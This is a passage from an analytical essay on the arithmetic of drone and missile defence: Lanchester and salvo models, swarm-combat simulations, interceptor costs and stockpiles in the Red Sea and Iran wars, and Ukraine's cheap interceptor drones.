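The best-known model of numbers in battle comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out during the First World War. Two forces shoot at each other continuously. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of aircraft still flying on each side, *a* the rate at which one *x* aircraft destroys enemies, and *b* the rate at which one *y* aircraft does. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*b* × *y*

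d*y*/d*t* = −*a* × *x*

The first line gives the speed at which the *x* side shrinks, which depends on how many enemies are left and how well each one shoots. The second does the same for the *y* side. Dividing one by the other gives *a* × *x* × d*x* = *b* × *y* × d*y*, and adding this up over the battle shows that one quantity never changes:

*a* × *x*² − *b* × *y*² = constant

The *x* side wins if *a* × *x*² is larger than *b* × *y*² at the start. Doubling the size of a force therefore makes it four times as strong, while doubling the lethality of its weapons makes it only twice as strong. Size has the greater effect because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Before machine guns and modern artillery, according to Davis, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful.

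The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military, has applied the law to robotic aircraft. Its report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) treats quantity versus quality as one of the four competitions and concludes that the US military should look for ways to use AI to build mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes its central example, in which one side has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 simpler ones.

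9 × 300² = 810,000

950² = 902,500

The simpler force wins with about 304 aircraft still flying, which is the square root of the difference. It loses nearly 650 aircraft to destroy the other side's 300. Nine hundred would have been enough for a draw, because three times as many aircraft offset a ninefold advantage in the effectiveness of each one.

The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller aircraft. The RAND researchers think this is probably about as large an advantage as either side could get over a capable opponent, and the result depends on that estimate. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis of air combat that gave the American side an advantage of 27 to 1 over China. If 27 were the right factor, the simpler side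 would lose with 950 aircraft and would need about 1,560 to win.

The costs are also less certain than the arithmetic. With a factor of nine, the simpler force wins on an equal budget if each of its aircraft costs less than a third as much as the enemy's. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that China's J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. But unlike the J-20, the 300 superb fighters in the example have no pilots, so they would also save the cost of cockpits, ejection seats and pilot training, and the price ratio would probably be smaller than 4.7.

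The square law also assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the first minute, moves to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last, never runs out of missiles and never turns back. Changing one of these assumptions can reverse the result. Suppose the 950 arrive in two waves of 475. The first wave has a strength of 475² = 225,625 against 810,000, so it loses, and 255 of the 300 fighters survive. They then beat the second wave and have 200 aircraft left. Fighters that can hit the enemy from beyond the enemy's range get a similar benefit without relying on an enemy mistake, because only part of the larger force can shoot at any moment.

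### Hughes's salvo equation

A more basic difficulty with applying Lanchester's law to a Shahed raid is that Shaheds don't shoot at the interceptors. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, developed a model for warships firing missiles at each other that comes much closer. If *A* ships fire one salvo at *B* ships, the number of *B* ships that the salvo puts out of action is

Δ*B* = (*α* × *A* − *z* × *B*) / *w*

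Here *α* is the number of well-aimed missiles that each attacking ship fires, *z* is the number of incoming missiles that each defending ship can shoot down, and *w* is the number of hits it takes to put one defending ship out of action. The number of defending ships put out of action is the number of missiles fired minus the number the defence stops, divided by *w*. The result can't be less than zero or more than *B*.

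The drone example fits this model if the four channels are four vehicles that can each destroy 9.6 drones, two hits knock out a vehicle, and the drones aim at the vehicles themselves. A salvo of 38 drones then does no damage. With nine more, over eight drones survive after the defence has destroyed all it can, enough to hit each vehicle twice and knock out the whole defence. Lanchester's law has no such sudden jump in losses, because both sides wear down gradually.

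According to Davis, Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships and found the opposite. A few powerful ships can lose to a weaker, dispersed fleet that strikes first, because a ship that sinks takes its unfired missiles with it.

Davis argues that drones are salvo weapons and that Hughes's model therefore fits them better than Lanchester's. A drone guides itself or is guided from far away while the crew that launched it moves or hides, the defender can shoot it down on the way, and it does a lot of damage at once. This argument is convincing for one-way attack drones in a massed attack, but less so for FPV drones, which often arrive singly throughout the day. Hundreds of crews flying them one at a time along a front produce something like a steady stream of fire. Davis accepts that the line between salvo and continuous fire isn't always clear, since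 even rifles have to reload. Lanchester's law still suits a fight between armed aircraft that survive their own attacks, as in the RAND example.

### Why gathering forces has become dangerous

Davis uses the two models to explain what he calls the "mass effect". An army has to gather troops to take or hold a position, but gathered troops are easy to find and draw more drones than they can stop. Davis calculates that a single FPV operator can attack an approaching tank six times before it is close enough to fire back. So a force has to stay dispersed across the wide zone where both sides can find and hit each other, come together quickly for the assault, and scatter again. Lanchester's advice to concentrate applies only in the short time after the force has suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones. A company that stays too long on a position it has just taken may lose everyone there.

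How far this holds depends on how well the other side can see. Davis thinks weather, jamming and deception still keep the battlefield from being fully transparent, but tanks and large formations stand out when several kinds of sensor are used together.

Dispersal weakens air defence, though. Four vehicles guarding one place can destroy 38 drones. If they are spread over four towns, each can destroy fewer than ten, and the attacker can send all 60 drones to one town, where 50 get through. Dispersal works for soldiers and launchers that can hide, but a power station can't, so the channels defending it need to be close enough together to share the targets.

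### What recent simulations found

The arithmetic so far treats every engagement as alike. Simulations can follow each drone as it flies, turns and shoots, so they can test what matters besides numbers.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated two armed swarms, one attacking a valuable target and the other launched from the target to defend it. Each drone shot at its nearest enemy and was less likely to destroy it at longer range, and the attackers steered around the defenders. The simulations tested 50, 75 or 100 attackers against 30 to 400 defenders and varied both sides' weapon ranges and rates of fire, averaging five random starts for each combination.

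In one run, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers went round the defenders, who then had to turn and chase them.

Across all the runs, the outcome depended on how the number of defenders compared with an "effective" number of attackers:

*N*eff = *K* × *N* × (*λ*a / *λ*d)^0.6

*N* is the actual number of attackers, *λ*a and *λ*d are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire, and *K* is a factor that depends on range. When the two sides' ranges are similar, *K* is about 5 × e^(−1.8*r*), where *r* is the defenders' range divided by the attackers'. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts the effective attack by only about a third, so doubling their number helps more. Lanchester's square law would give an exponent of 0.5, close to the simulated result.

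Clark and colleagues estimate that victory takes about twice *N*eff defenders. They also pose a choice between two types of defender but don't work out the answer. By that estimate, defeating 50 attackers would take about 99 defenders of a type with double the attackers' rate of fire but two-thirds of their range, or about 83 of a type that matches the attackers in both. The faster-firing type is the better buy only if each one costs at least 17 per cent less. Twice *N*eff may be optimistic, because on the curve that Clark and colleagues fitted to their results, at least a fifth of the attackers would survive against that many defenders.

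Short-range defenders did far worse than this formula implies. Below a critical weapons range, the effective size of the attack rose by a factor of 10 to 100, so 50 attackers counted as 500 to 5,000. Clark and colleagues suspect that the critical range is related to the distance at which attackers swerve away, since a defender whose weapon is too short never gets a good shot. They kept that distance fixed in every run, so they could not test this. If very cheap interceptors fall below the critical range, no affordable number of them would make up for a factor of 100.

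Their other scenario of this kind is easier for the defence. Attackers scatter at random angles, up to 45 degrees either side of the direct line to their target, and faster defenders chase them down. Each defender can destroy any number of attackers. Up to a threshold, extra attackers add little to the time the chase takes. Beyond it, the defence is saturated and the time grows in proportion to the number of attackers. Doubling the defenders multiplied the threshold by 2.8, perhaps because a larger group leaves shorter gaps for each member to cover. When an optimising program planned the routes instead, five defenders did a job that had taken ten, though Clark and colleagues warn that the program may be too slow to use during a real attack.

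An overloaded defence can also reduce damage by choosing its targets better. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates 50 drones attacking three zones of different value, defended by four guns that must turn to aim at each drone and then recharge for half a second. Palmas trained a program by trial and error to pick each gun's target and compared it with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks. Average damage fell from 52.1 per cent with the rule to 40.7 per cent with the program, but the drones still did substantial damage. The guns tracked targets 67 per cent of the time with the program and 53 per cent with the rule, so part of the gain came from wasting less time. The rule was a weak comparison because it ranked drones by explosive power and closeness to the zones and ignored how far a gun had to turn.

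In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from the American military research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen (2026) studied the same choice when the defence has enough interceptors. Between 8 and 12 intruders flew at several targets defended by 10 to 16 faster guard drones. There were always at least as many guards as intruders, and each guard could destroy one intruder. Allen counted a defence as successful only if it stopped every intruder.

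When each guard chased the nearest intruder, the guards stopped 80 per cent of the evasive intruders but stopped all of them in only 14.6 per cent of trials, because several guards would chase the same intruder and leave others untouched. Success rose to 94.6 per cent with a central planner that gave full credit for the first guard sent to each intruder and a tenth as much for the second. Allen's method treated the intruders as opponents who would choose the best manoeuvres available to them. It computed a plan for each side that neither could improve on alone, and recomputed both after the guards had flown the first part of theirs. This raised success to 96.8 per cent.

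The comparison used the same 500 random set-ups for both methods, and Allen puts the probability that the game-theoretic one is really better at 99.9 per cent. But the difference is about 11 trials out of 500, while ordinary coordination accounted for 80 percentage points. Against intruders that flew without evasive turns, the two methods scored 95.8 and 96.6 per cent, which are hard to tell apart. The guards were never outnumbered, so the result is weak evidence about saturation.

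Both planners also knew where every drone was at all times. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, tested how a defence performs without that knowledge. Six defenders protected a cylinder of airspace against ten attackers. The defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers and go on to another target after each capture. A central program ranked the attackers by urgency and danger, assigned defenders to them, and revised the assignments as it went. The defenders intercepted 99.9 per cent of attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6 per cent over another 5,000 with sensors that missed some drones and gave wrong positions for others.

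That drop is worse than it sounds if a single hit would be a disaster. If each of ten attackers has an 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 21 per cent. In a separate set of 100 runs, Pandey and Muniraj found no breach in 23 per cent, and in only 7 per cent when a simpler, greedy rule assigned the defenders. Removing the part of the program that predicted future risk left the share of runs with no breach about the same and cut the average running time from 2.6 seconds to 0.4. Stopping every attacker is much harder in larger attacks. Even a defence that stops 99 per cent of drones will let at least one through in 45 per cent of attacks by 60.

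### Simulated attacks and real ones

All four studies used computer simulations rather than flight tests, and the programmer sets the chance that a shot kills. The results can show which of two tactics works better under the same conditions, but not what share of a real raid would get through. Allen found, as did Pandey and Muniraj, that careful assignment beats a simple rule by a wide margin. Clark and colleagues say that their exponents apply to their own model and may differ in another.

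The simulated attackers are also much easier to defend against than real ones. Allen's intruders can't see the guards, and they make evasive turns at preset times. Palmas's drones follow set paths and include no decoys. A real attacker studies the last raid and changes the next by adding decoys, approaching from a new direction or waiting until the launchers are empty. The models also omit the problems of real defending crews, who get tired, lose their radio links and have to avoid shooting down friendly drones.

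Allen also left out intruders faster than the guards. The guards would have to meet them head-on at hundreds of metres a second, and at that speed the program's simplified test for interception would have produced meaningless numbers. Ukrainian crews face such faster intruders when they send interceptor drones against the jet-powered Geran-4.

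## Missile defence in the Red Sea and the Gulf

Since late 2023 the United States and its partners have used expensive missiles against large numbers of cheap weapons in three campaigns: the defence of shipping in the Red Sea, the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Press reports often overstate the cost of stopping drones by counting every interceptor fired, including the most expensive ones, which were used against Houthi and Iranian ballistic missiles.

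A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns briefly, coasts in a high arc and falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. At 2 kilometres a second it covers 42 kilometres in 21 seconds, while a Shahed drone needs 14 minutes. Two American interceptors, the army's THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) and the navy's SM-3, are built only for ballistic missiles and can't hit drones. THAAD destroys warheads near the edge of the atmosphere, and the SM-3 destroys them in space. The Patriot and the navy's SM-2 and SM-6 can hit both drones and much faster weapons, so totals for those missiles include both uses.

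### The Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, and American destroyers spent more than a year shooting down the weapons they launched. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* estimates that the navy used about 200 SM-2s and SM-6s. The destroyers carried few cheaper weapons that could protect another ship some distance away, so at first they often fired these missiles at drones.

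According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, the US Navy fired fewer expensive interceptors as it became better at using cheaper air-to-air and ship-based weapons. The missiles that American and British forces fired on 9 January 2024 cost about $700,000 for each Houthi weapon they stopped, which is far too much to spend on stopping a drone but well below the price of a Patriot interceptor.

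The defence protected American warships, none of which was hit, much better than it protected the trade route. The Houthis sank four merchant ships and captured another. Most of the traffic still went round Africa, because even a small chance of losing a tanker is enough for a shipping company to choose the longer route.

### What brought the drones down

Fighter aircraft made many of the interceptions. In the opening days of the 2026 war, the Emirates stopped 94 per cent of the drones. Grieco estimates that the country spent $500,000 to $1.5 million to stop each one, roughly the price of one to three air-to-air missiles and far less than that of a Patriot interceptor.

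The cheaper method is the APKWS, a guided rocket that American pilots began firing at Houthi drones in 2024. It adds a section with a laser sensor and small steering fins to a 70-millimetre unguided rocket of a type that armies have used for decades. The pilot, or another aircraft, points a laser at the drone, and the rocket steers towards the reflected light. An F-15E can carry 42 of these rockets, compared with eight air-to-air missiles. But the laser has to stay on the drone until the rocket arrives, and cloud can block the beam.

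The rocket costs about $35,000, but flying the aircraft also costs money. If a fighter costs $30,000 an hour to fly, a two-hour patrol costs $60,000.

| What happens on the patrol | Cost per drone destroyed |
|---|---|
| One kill with one AIM-9 missile | $560,000 |
| One kill with one rocket | $95,000 |
| Four kills with four rockets | $50,000 |
| Four kills with eight rockets | $85,000 |

Against a $35,000 Shahed, the cost-exchange ratio falls from 16 with the missile to between 1.4 and 2.7 with the rocket. The ratio reaches 1.4 only when a patrol finds several drones, so rockets are most cost-effective against a massed attack. An attacker who sends a few drones at a time throughout the day makes the defender pay for many hours of flying that destroy few drones.

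Guns are cheaper still. The rounds that RUSI counted in the Iran war cost about $49 each, so a burst of 300 costs about $15,000. But a rapid-fire gun reaches little more than a mile and protects only what is next to it. Helicopters can bring a gun to the drone, since they fly about as fast as a Shahed. In March 2024 a French naval helicopter shot down a Houthi drone over the Red Sea with a machine gun. Nearly all the cost of shooting down a drone this way is flying time.

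None of these weapons can stop a ballistic missile.

### The 12-day war of June 2025

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and roughly 1,000 drones at Israel. Israel's military reported stopping about 86 per cent of the missiles and more than 99 per cent of the drones. A Shahed takes over five hours to fly the more than 1,000 kilometres to Israel, and fighters could hunt the drones the whole way. The missiles arrived in minutes, and those that got through killed about 30 people.

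Israel fired its own Arrow interceptors, and the United States helped by firing more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, according to CSIS. At $15 million each, the THAADs cost about $2.3 billion. The SM-3s cost another $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion, a wide range because the price of one version rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million in three years. The US interceptors, worth $3 billion or more in total, were all used against ballistic missiles.

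The number of interceptors used was more worrying than their cost. By CSIS's count, American forces had received 534 THAAD interceptors in all. The army's eight batteries hold 48 each, which leaves 150 for reloads. The United States fired that many in 12 days while defending Israel.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. In between, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (Epic Fury was the American name for the operation) estimates that the coalition intercepted up to 90 per cent of the missiles and drones fired at the bases. By June the Gulf states alone had intercepted more than 7,000 ballistic missiles and drones, according to the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted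 over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). If they also stopped 90 per cent, nearly 800 weapons got through. Neither figure separates drones from missiles, and the interception rate was probably higher for drones, as it had been over Israel.

The defenders faced the heaviest fighting for only about five days. Iranian attacks then fell by 80 to 90 per cent, presumably in part because coalition aircraft were bombing the launchers. The defence that seemed to be coping in April was therefore facing a fraction of the attack it had met in early March.

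CSIS estimates that the war cost the US Defense Department about $40 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions. Much of the munitions spending was for bombs and missiles fired at Iran. The Patriot and THAAD interceptors that CSIS thinks American forces used cost between $7 billion and $10 billion, at $3.9 million per Patriot (the price in Small Wars Journal) and $15 million per THAAD. Other air defence munitions add to this. CSIS assumed that partners shot down about half of the incoming weapons at their own expense, and that crews fired one interceptor at a target and fired again only if it missed. Crews that followed the American protocol of two missiles per target would have used more.

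The weapons that got through did $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion of damage to American bases. CSIS found no stray craters in satellite images, so the Iranian strikes were precise. Most of the buildings they hit were unusable afterwards. Iran aimed at barracks, gyms and dining halls as well as military facilities, but American commanders had moved many people out or under cover. Thirteen Americans died, along with around 40 people in Israel and at least 30 in the Gulf states.

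Judged by money alone, firing the Patriots and THAADs was sensible. If a tenth of the attack did $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion of damage, the other nine-tenths might have done $36 billion to $85 billion. This estimate is crude, because a building can be destroyed only once and Iran presumably aimed at the best targets first. But even a third of the lower figure is $12 billion, more than those interceptors cost.

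The ceasefire did not hold. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) describes a preliminary agreement in June, followed by new American strikes on 8 July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The Houthis joined the war in July, declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia and struck two Saudi tankers, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran war spreads to Red Sea and Caspian*. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that Iran was now aiming at sleeping quarters and recreation buildings to kill a steady number of Americans and turn American voters against the war. This strategy requires far fewer hits than closing a base.

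The United States paused its strikes in late July, but the war continued at a lower level. On 18 November, Gulf states again shot down Iranian and Houthi missiles and drones after an American strike on Qeshm Island (Alashray 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). Two days later, de Guzman (2026) wrote in *‘We’ve Got Time’* that President Trump was in no hurry to make any major decision on renewed fighting before January. Meanwhile, Israel was warning Washington that Iran had rebuilt its missile and drone arsenals, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Weighs New Strikes On Iran* (2026).

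### Stocks and how long they take to rebuild

The size of the American stockpile is secret. CSIS estimates it from budget documents and press reports, and the Pentagon has not confirmed its estimates (Defense News, 2026).

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| American stock before the war | 2,330 | 360, later revised to 452 |
| Used by the April ceasefire | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| Left in late July | under 1,000 | 234–278 |
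| Current output a year, all customers | 650 | 96 |
| Planned output a year | 2,000 | 400 |
| Stock back to its pre-war level | mid-2029 | end of 2029 |

These estimates are rough, especially for THAAD. The April numbers imply that between 70 and 170 interceptors remained, while the July numbers, after more fighting, imply at least 234. The figure of 452 comes from ANI's *US Missile Reserves "Severely Depleted" in Iran Conflict* (2026). The estimate probably changed because the Pentagon had moved its own THAAD orders ahead of its allies' orders, so the army received interceptors that earlier documents had not scheduled until 2027. The Patriot estimates are steadier, and Army Times (2026) reports that about 65 per cent of the stock had gone by July.

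Production explains most of the problem. Factories build 650 Patriots a year, and half go to other countries, so American forces receive about 325, or less than one a day. During the 39 days of fighting, they fired between 27 and 37 a day, so each day used up more than a month of deliveries. At 325 a year, replacing the Patriots fired before the ceasefire would take 3.3 to 4.4 years. The Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* gives only 172 American deliveries in the 2026 fiscal year, and at that rate replacement could take between six and eight years.

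The Pentagon has the money to replace the Patriots that have been fired, but the new missiles will take several years to arrive. In July the army gave the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a Patriot contract worth up to $58.6 billion, more than ten times the value of the Patriots fired by April. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS paper by Park and Mark Cancian, sets out the timeline. After Congress approves the funds, the Pentagon needs several months to negotiate a contract. The manufacturer then needs two to three years or more to deliver the first missile, and up to another year to deliver the rest of the batch. The 3,203 Patriots in the army's 2027 budget request should start to arrive in May 2029.

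These factories mostly lack the spare machines and trained workers they would need to speed up production. After the Cold War, the Pentagon expected short wars against weaker enemies and told its suppliers to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. The remaining companies set up their plants to build small numbers efficiently. Over the past decade, the United States bought an average of 225 Patriot missiles a year. The armed services also tend to cut missiles first when budgets are tight, because missiles stored in bunkers are less visible than a ship, which can be seen for 30 years.

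Irregular orders also give manufacturers little reason to build new production lines, since one large emergency order may be followed by none. CSIS blames this kind of uncertainty for the jump in the SM-3's price. Existing Patriot plants could in principle build 2,000 interceptors a year, but only after the manufacturer hires more staff and clears bottlenecks among its suppliers.

The United States can get interceptors sooner by taking those its allies have ordered. Seventeen countries besides the United States and Ukraine use the Patriot, and since 2020 allies have ordered nearly 1,900 of its newest type of interceptor. Saudi Arabia is still waiting for some of the 360 THAAD interceptors it bought in 2017, and it fired many of its own interceptors against Iran. Each interceptor the United States diverts leaves an ally short, and allies that wait long enough will look for another supplier.

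The cheap weapons that stop drones can also be built in much larger numbers. BAE Systems, which makes the guidance kit for the APKWS, can build more than 20,000 kits a year, about 30 times the output of Patriot interceptors.

### How much of the shortage drones caused

CSIS does not say how many Patriots were fired at drones rather than ballistic missiles, but some were, including eight at a single drone in March. Cheaper ways to stop drones could have saved only those Patriots. If they were one in five of the total, that would be 210 to 290 missiles worth about $1 billion, which is a small part of a $40 billion war but equal to eight to eleven months of American deliveries. Using Patriots on drones is therefore a more serious mistake than the cost-exchange ratio suggests, but it is not the main reason for the shortage unless the true share was much higher than a fifth.

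All the THAAD interceptors and probably most of the Patriots were fired at ballistic missiles, against which CSIS sees no good alternative. Navy ships with suitable interceptors were generally too far away. But drones can make ballistic missiles more dangerous by helping to use up the Patriots first, as may have happened in Jordan in July.

### Success, and what it cost elsewhere

CSIS argues that the air defence campaign largely succeeded, because Iranian attacks did not stop American and allied forces from operating. That is a reasonable test for an air force, and the evidence supports CSIS's conclusion. Aircraft kept flying from the region throughout, and casualties stayed low by the standards of war.

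But Iran was not necessarily trying to make the Americans fail that test. It could also gain by frightening tanker crews, damaging the Gulf economies or killing enough soldiers to make the war unpopular. The Pentagon is reviewing whether to go on using all of the damaged bases, which is hard to reconcile with a complete success.

The war also left fewer interceptors for places it didn't reach. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), a summary of work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, notes that American defences in the western Pacific depend on the same interceptors. Before the war, two of the eight THAAD batteries were in Guam and South Korea, and parts of the Korean battery seem to have gone to the Middle East. Ukraine, which has no other good defence against Russian ballistic missiles, has few Patriots left and wanted 300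 more for the winter.

CSIS thinks the United States has enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the danger is another war starting before the stocks recover. Trump has said that the reserves are "in very good shape", but an official told ABC News that crucial stockpiles were "extremely low" (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026). *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), the November CSIS update, describes a few types as critically short.

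The war made an already known shortage much worse. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned in December 2025 that the shortage would last into 2030.

Park says the skill that American forces showed may deter China until the stocks recover, because China last fought a war in 1979. This is the weakest part of the case. Skilled crews still need munitions, and these crews showed their skill against an opponent whose attacks fell by 80 per cent or more within a week. China has far more launchers than Iran, spread over a much larger country, so American forces could not count on silencing them that quickly.

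On the whole, the defence succeeded, but the United States could not have repeated it soon. The United States was right to fire Patriots and THAADs at ballistic missiles heading for crowded bases, because the alternative was to let them land. The navy had already learned in the Red Sea that cheaper weapons could stop drones, but too few of these weapons were in place when the Gulf campaign began.

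## Cheap interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine has never had enough Patriots to use against drones, so it has had to stop Shaheds with weapons it could afford to use every night. By early 2026 the most promising of these was a drone that costs a few thousand dollars, flies up to the Shahed and explodes. Russia then moved much of its production to jet-powered drones that this interceptor could not catch, and Ukraine is now trying to build faster interceptors, which cost many times more.

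### Four years of Shaheds

Russia began launching Iranian-made Shaheds at Ukraine in 2022 and later built factories to make them itself. CSIS estimates that Russia launched an average of about 130 a week before September 2024. Six months later, the rate had reached about 1,100 a week.

Russia launched 728 drones on the heaviest day of July 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The average fell from 203 a day to 75 in early August. The institute suggested several possible reasons, including Ukrainian strikes on component factories and preparations for a larger raid. Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat* reports that Russia launched nearly 55,000 drones and decoys in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024. British Defence Intelligence (2026) attributes a small dip in December 2025 to bad weather.

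The table's monthly figures for 2026 come from Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026), the Kyiv Independent, and *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) by Owl Insight, a newsletter that adds up both sides' daily reports.

| Period | Drones and decoys launched a month | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | about 570 | not given | CSIS |
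| March 2025 | about 4,800 | about 90%, including misses | CSIS |
| July 2025 | about 6,300 | not given | Institute for Science and International Security |
| 2025, average | about 4,600 | 86% | Zaichenko |
| March 2026 | about 6,500 | under 85% | Reuters |
| May 2026 | nearly 7,500 | not given | Kyiv Independent |
| July 2026 | under 5,000 | not given | Kyiv Independent |
| November 2026, apparently nights only | 6,421 | 82% | Owl Insight |

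Most of these numbers come from Ukraine's air force, which reports how many drones Russia launched and how many Ukraine stopped. The air force has an interest in reporting a high interception rate, and Reuters could not verify its data. Still, it has reported many nights when its defenses did poorly, and its figures are a better guide than those from the companies that sell the interceptors.

### From missiles to machine guns

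Stopping 1,100 Shaheds a week with one $300,000 missile each would cost $330 million. Ukraine therefore assigned much of this work to mobile gun teams, soldiers with heavy machine guns on pickup trucks.

A truck and a gun are cheap, but the team has to be under the drone's path when the drone arrives. To get teams into position, Ukraine set up tens of thousands of acoustic sensors that pick up the sound of a Shahed's engine. A program called DELTA combines this tracking with radar data so that commanders can decide which team, jammer or aircraft should respond. Serdiuk's crew outside Kyiv is one of these gun teams.

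The gun teams are limited by their short reach. By June 2025 Russia was sending Shaheds too high for most machine guns to hit, and it launched 3,681 drones and decoys in the first 20 days of that month (Kunyzkyj 2025, *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?*). Fighter aircraft can fly that high, and an air force spokesman told Reuters that one F-16 can shoot down up to ten Shaheds a night. But Ukraine has few F-16s, and in October 2026 about half of them were in Europe for maintenance.

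### How an interceptor drone finds a Shahed

The typical interceptor is a 3D-printed plastic dome with four small propellers and a brick of explosive inside. Reuters visited a crew in a field in north-east Ukraine, where four soldiers sat in the back of a van watching a radar screen for Shaheds. About a thousand other crews were watching radar around the country. Once a Shahed appears, the crew has a few minutes before it flies out of range. They launch an interceptor and steer it towards the Shahed's position on the radar until the interceptor's camera picks up the Shahed. The pilot then flies the interceptor at the Shahed and sets off the charge.

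The interceptor also has to be faster than its target. If the Shahed is a distance *d* ahead and flies at speed *u*, an interceptor flying at speed *v* needs a time

*t* = *d* / (*v* − *u*)

to catch it from behind. At 200 km/h, an interceptor gains 30 km/h on a Shahed flying at 170 and needs ten minutes to close a gap of 5 kilometres, which is longer than most crews have. If the Shahed speeds up to 200, the interceptor never arrives. Something like this happened in 2025. The first interceptor to destroy a Shahed became ineffective after four months, according to Taras Tymochko of the military charity Come Back Alive, because Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 km/h to more than 200. Manufacturers then raised the speed of their interceptors to as much as 300 km/h, which cuts the same chase to three minutes.

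Weather also limits the interceptors. Borys, the crew's commander, recalled a night when his crew launched ten times without finding a single Shahed. On the night Reuters visited, the crew gave up when fog came down.

Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, describes a more automated system that adds optical and infrared sensors to the radar and microphones. It says onboard computers with machine vision steer the interceptor in the last stage, so operators only have to launch it in the right direction. Borys's crew did more than that, and in April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine was still working on automated guidance for bad weather. Machine vision probably helps the better-equipped crews a lot and others not at all. Some of the best pilots now work remotely, switching between video feeds from several regions while support staff in the field set up the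 drones and antennas.

### Prices, output and kills

Nearly everyone who quotes a price for interceptors benefits from quoting a low one. Manufacturers told Reuters that the cheapest cost less than $1,500. The head of Brave1, the state agency that promotes Ukrainian defence technology, put the price at about $1,000 (TWZ, *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*). Anna Gvozdiar, a defence ministry adviser, told a business summit that the average was up to $3,000 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026*, 2026). Wild Hornets' Sting costs about $2,500, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026).

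These price differences hardly matter, because even a $5,000 interceptor costs far less than a Shahed. The number of interceptors a crew uses for each kill matters more, but the evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. Just Security describes a two-person crew that shot down 23 Shaheds in one engagement with Stings. If none missed, the Stings cost about $57,500, less than the price of two Shaheds. Borys launched ten interceptors without a kill. He also said it would be worth using 50 interceptors on one Shahed, since the Shahed might destroy something far more valuable. Fifty Stings cost $125,000, three and a half times as much as the Shahed.

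By early 2026 Ukrainian companies could build up to 1,000 interceptors a day, Just Security reports, which is more than four for every drone and decoy that Russia launched in March. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms manufacturers, said in March that production was two to three times what the armed forces needed, whereas in January it had met 80 to 90 per cent of the need (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine downs Shahed with interceptor drone from surface platform for first time*, 2026). Manufacturers with a surplus want more orders or permission to export, so his figure may be too high. But the defence ministry also said that it had received more interceptors in four months than in all of 2025.

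According to the same ministry statement, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gets more interceptor drones in four months* (2026), interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 drones in March. This must include small drones near the front, since Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range ones that month. At 1,000 interceptors a day, a month's production could not have destroyed 33,000 drones even if every interceptor had hit one. Either production was already much higher, the count includes kills by other kinds of drone, or the count is too high.

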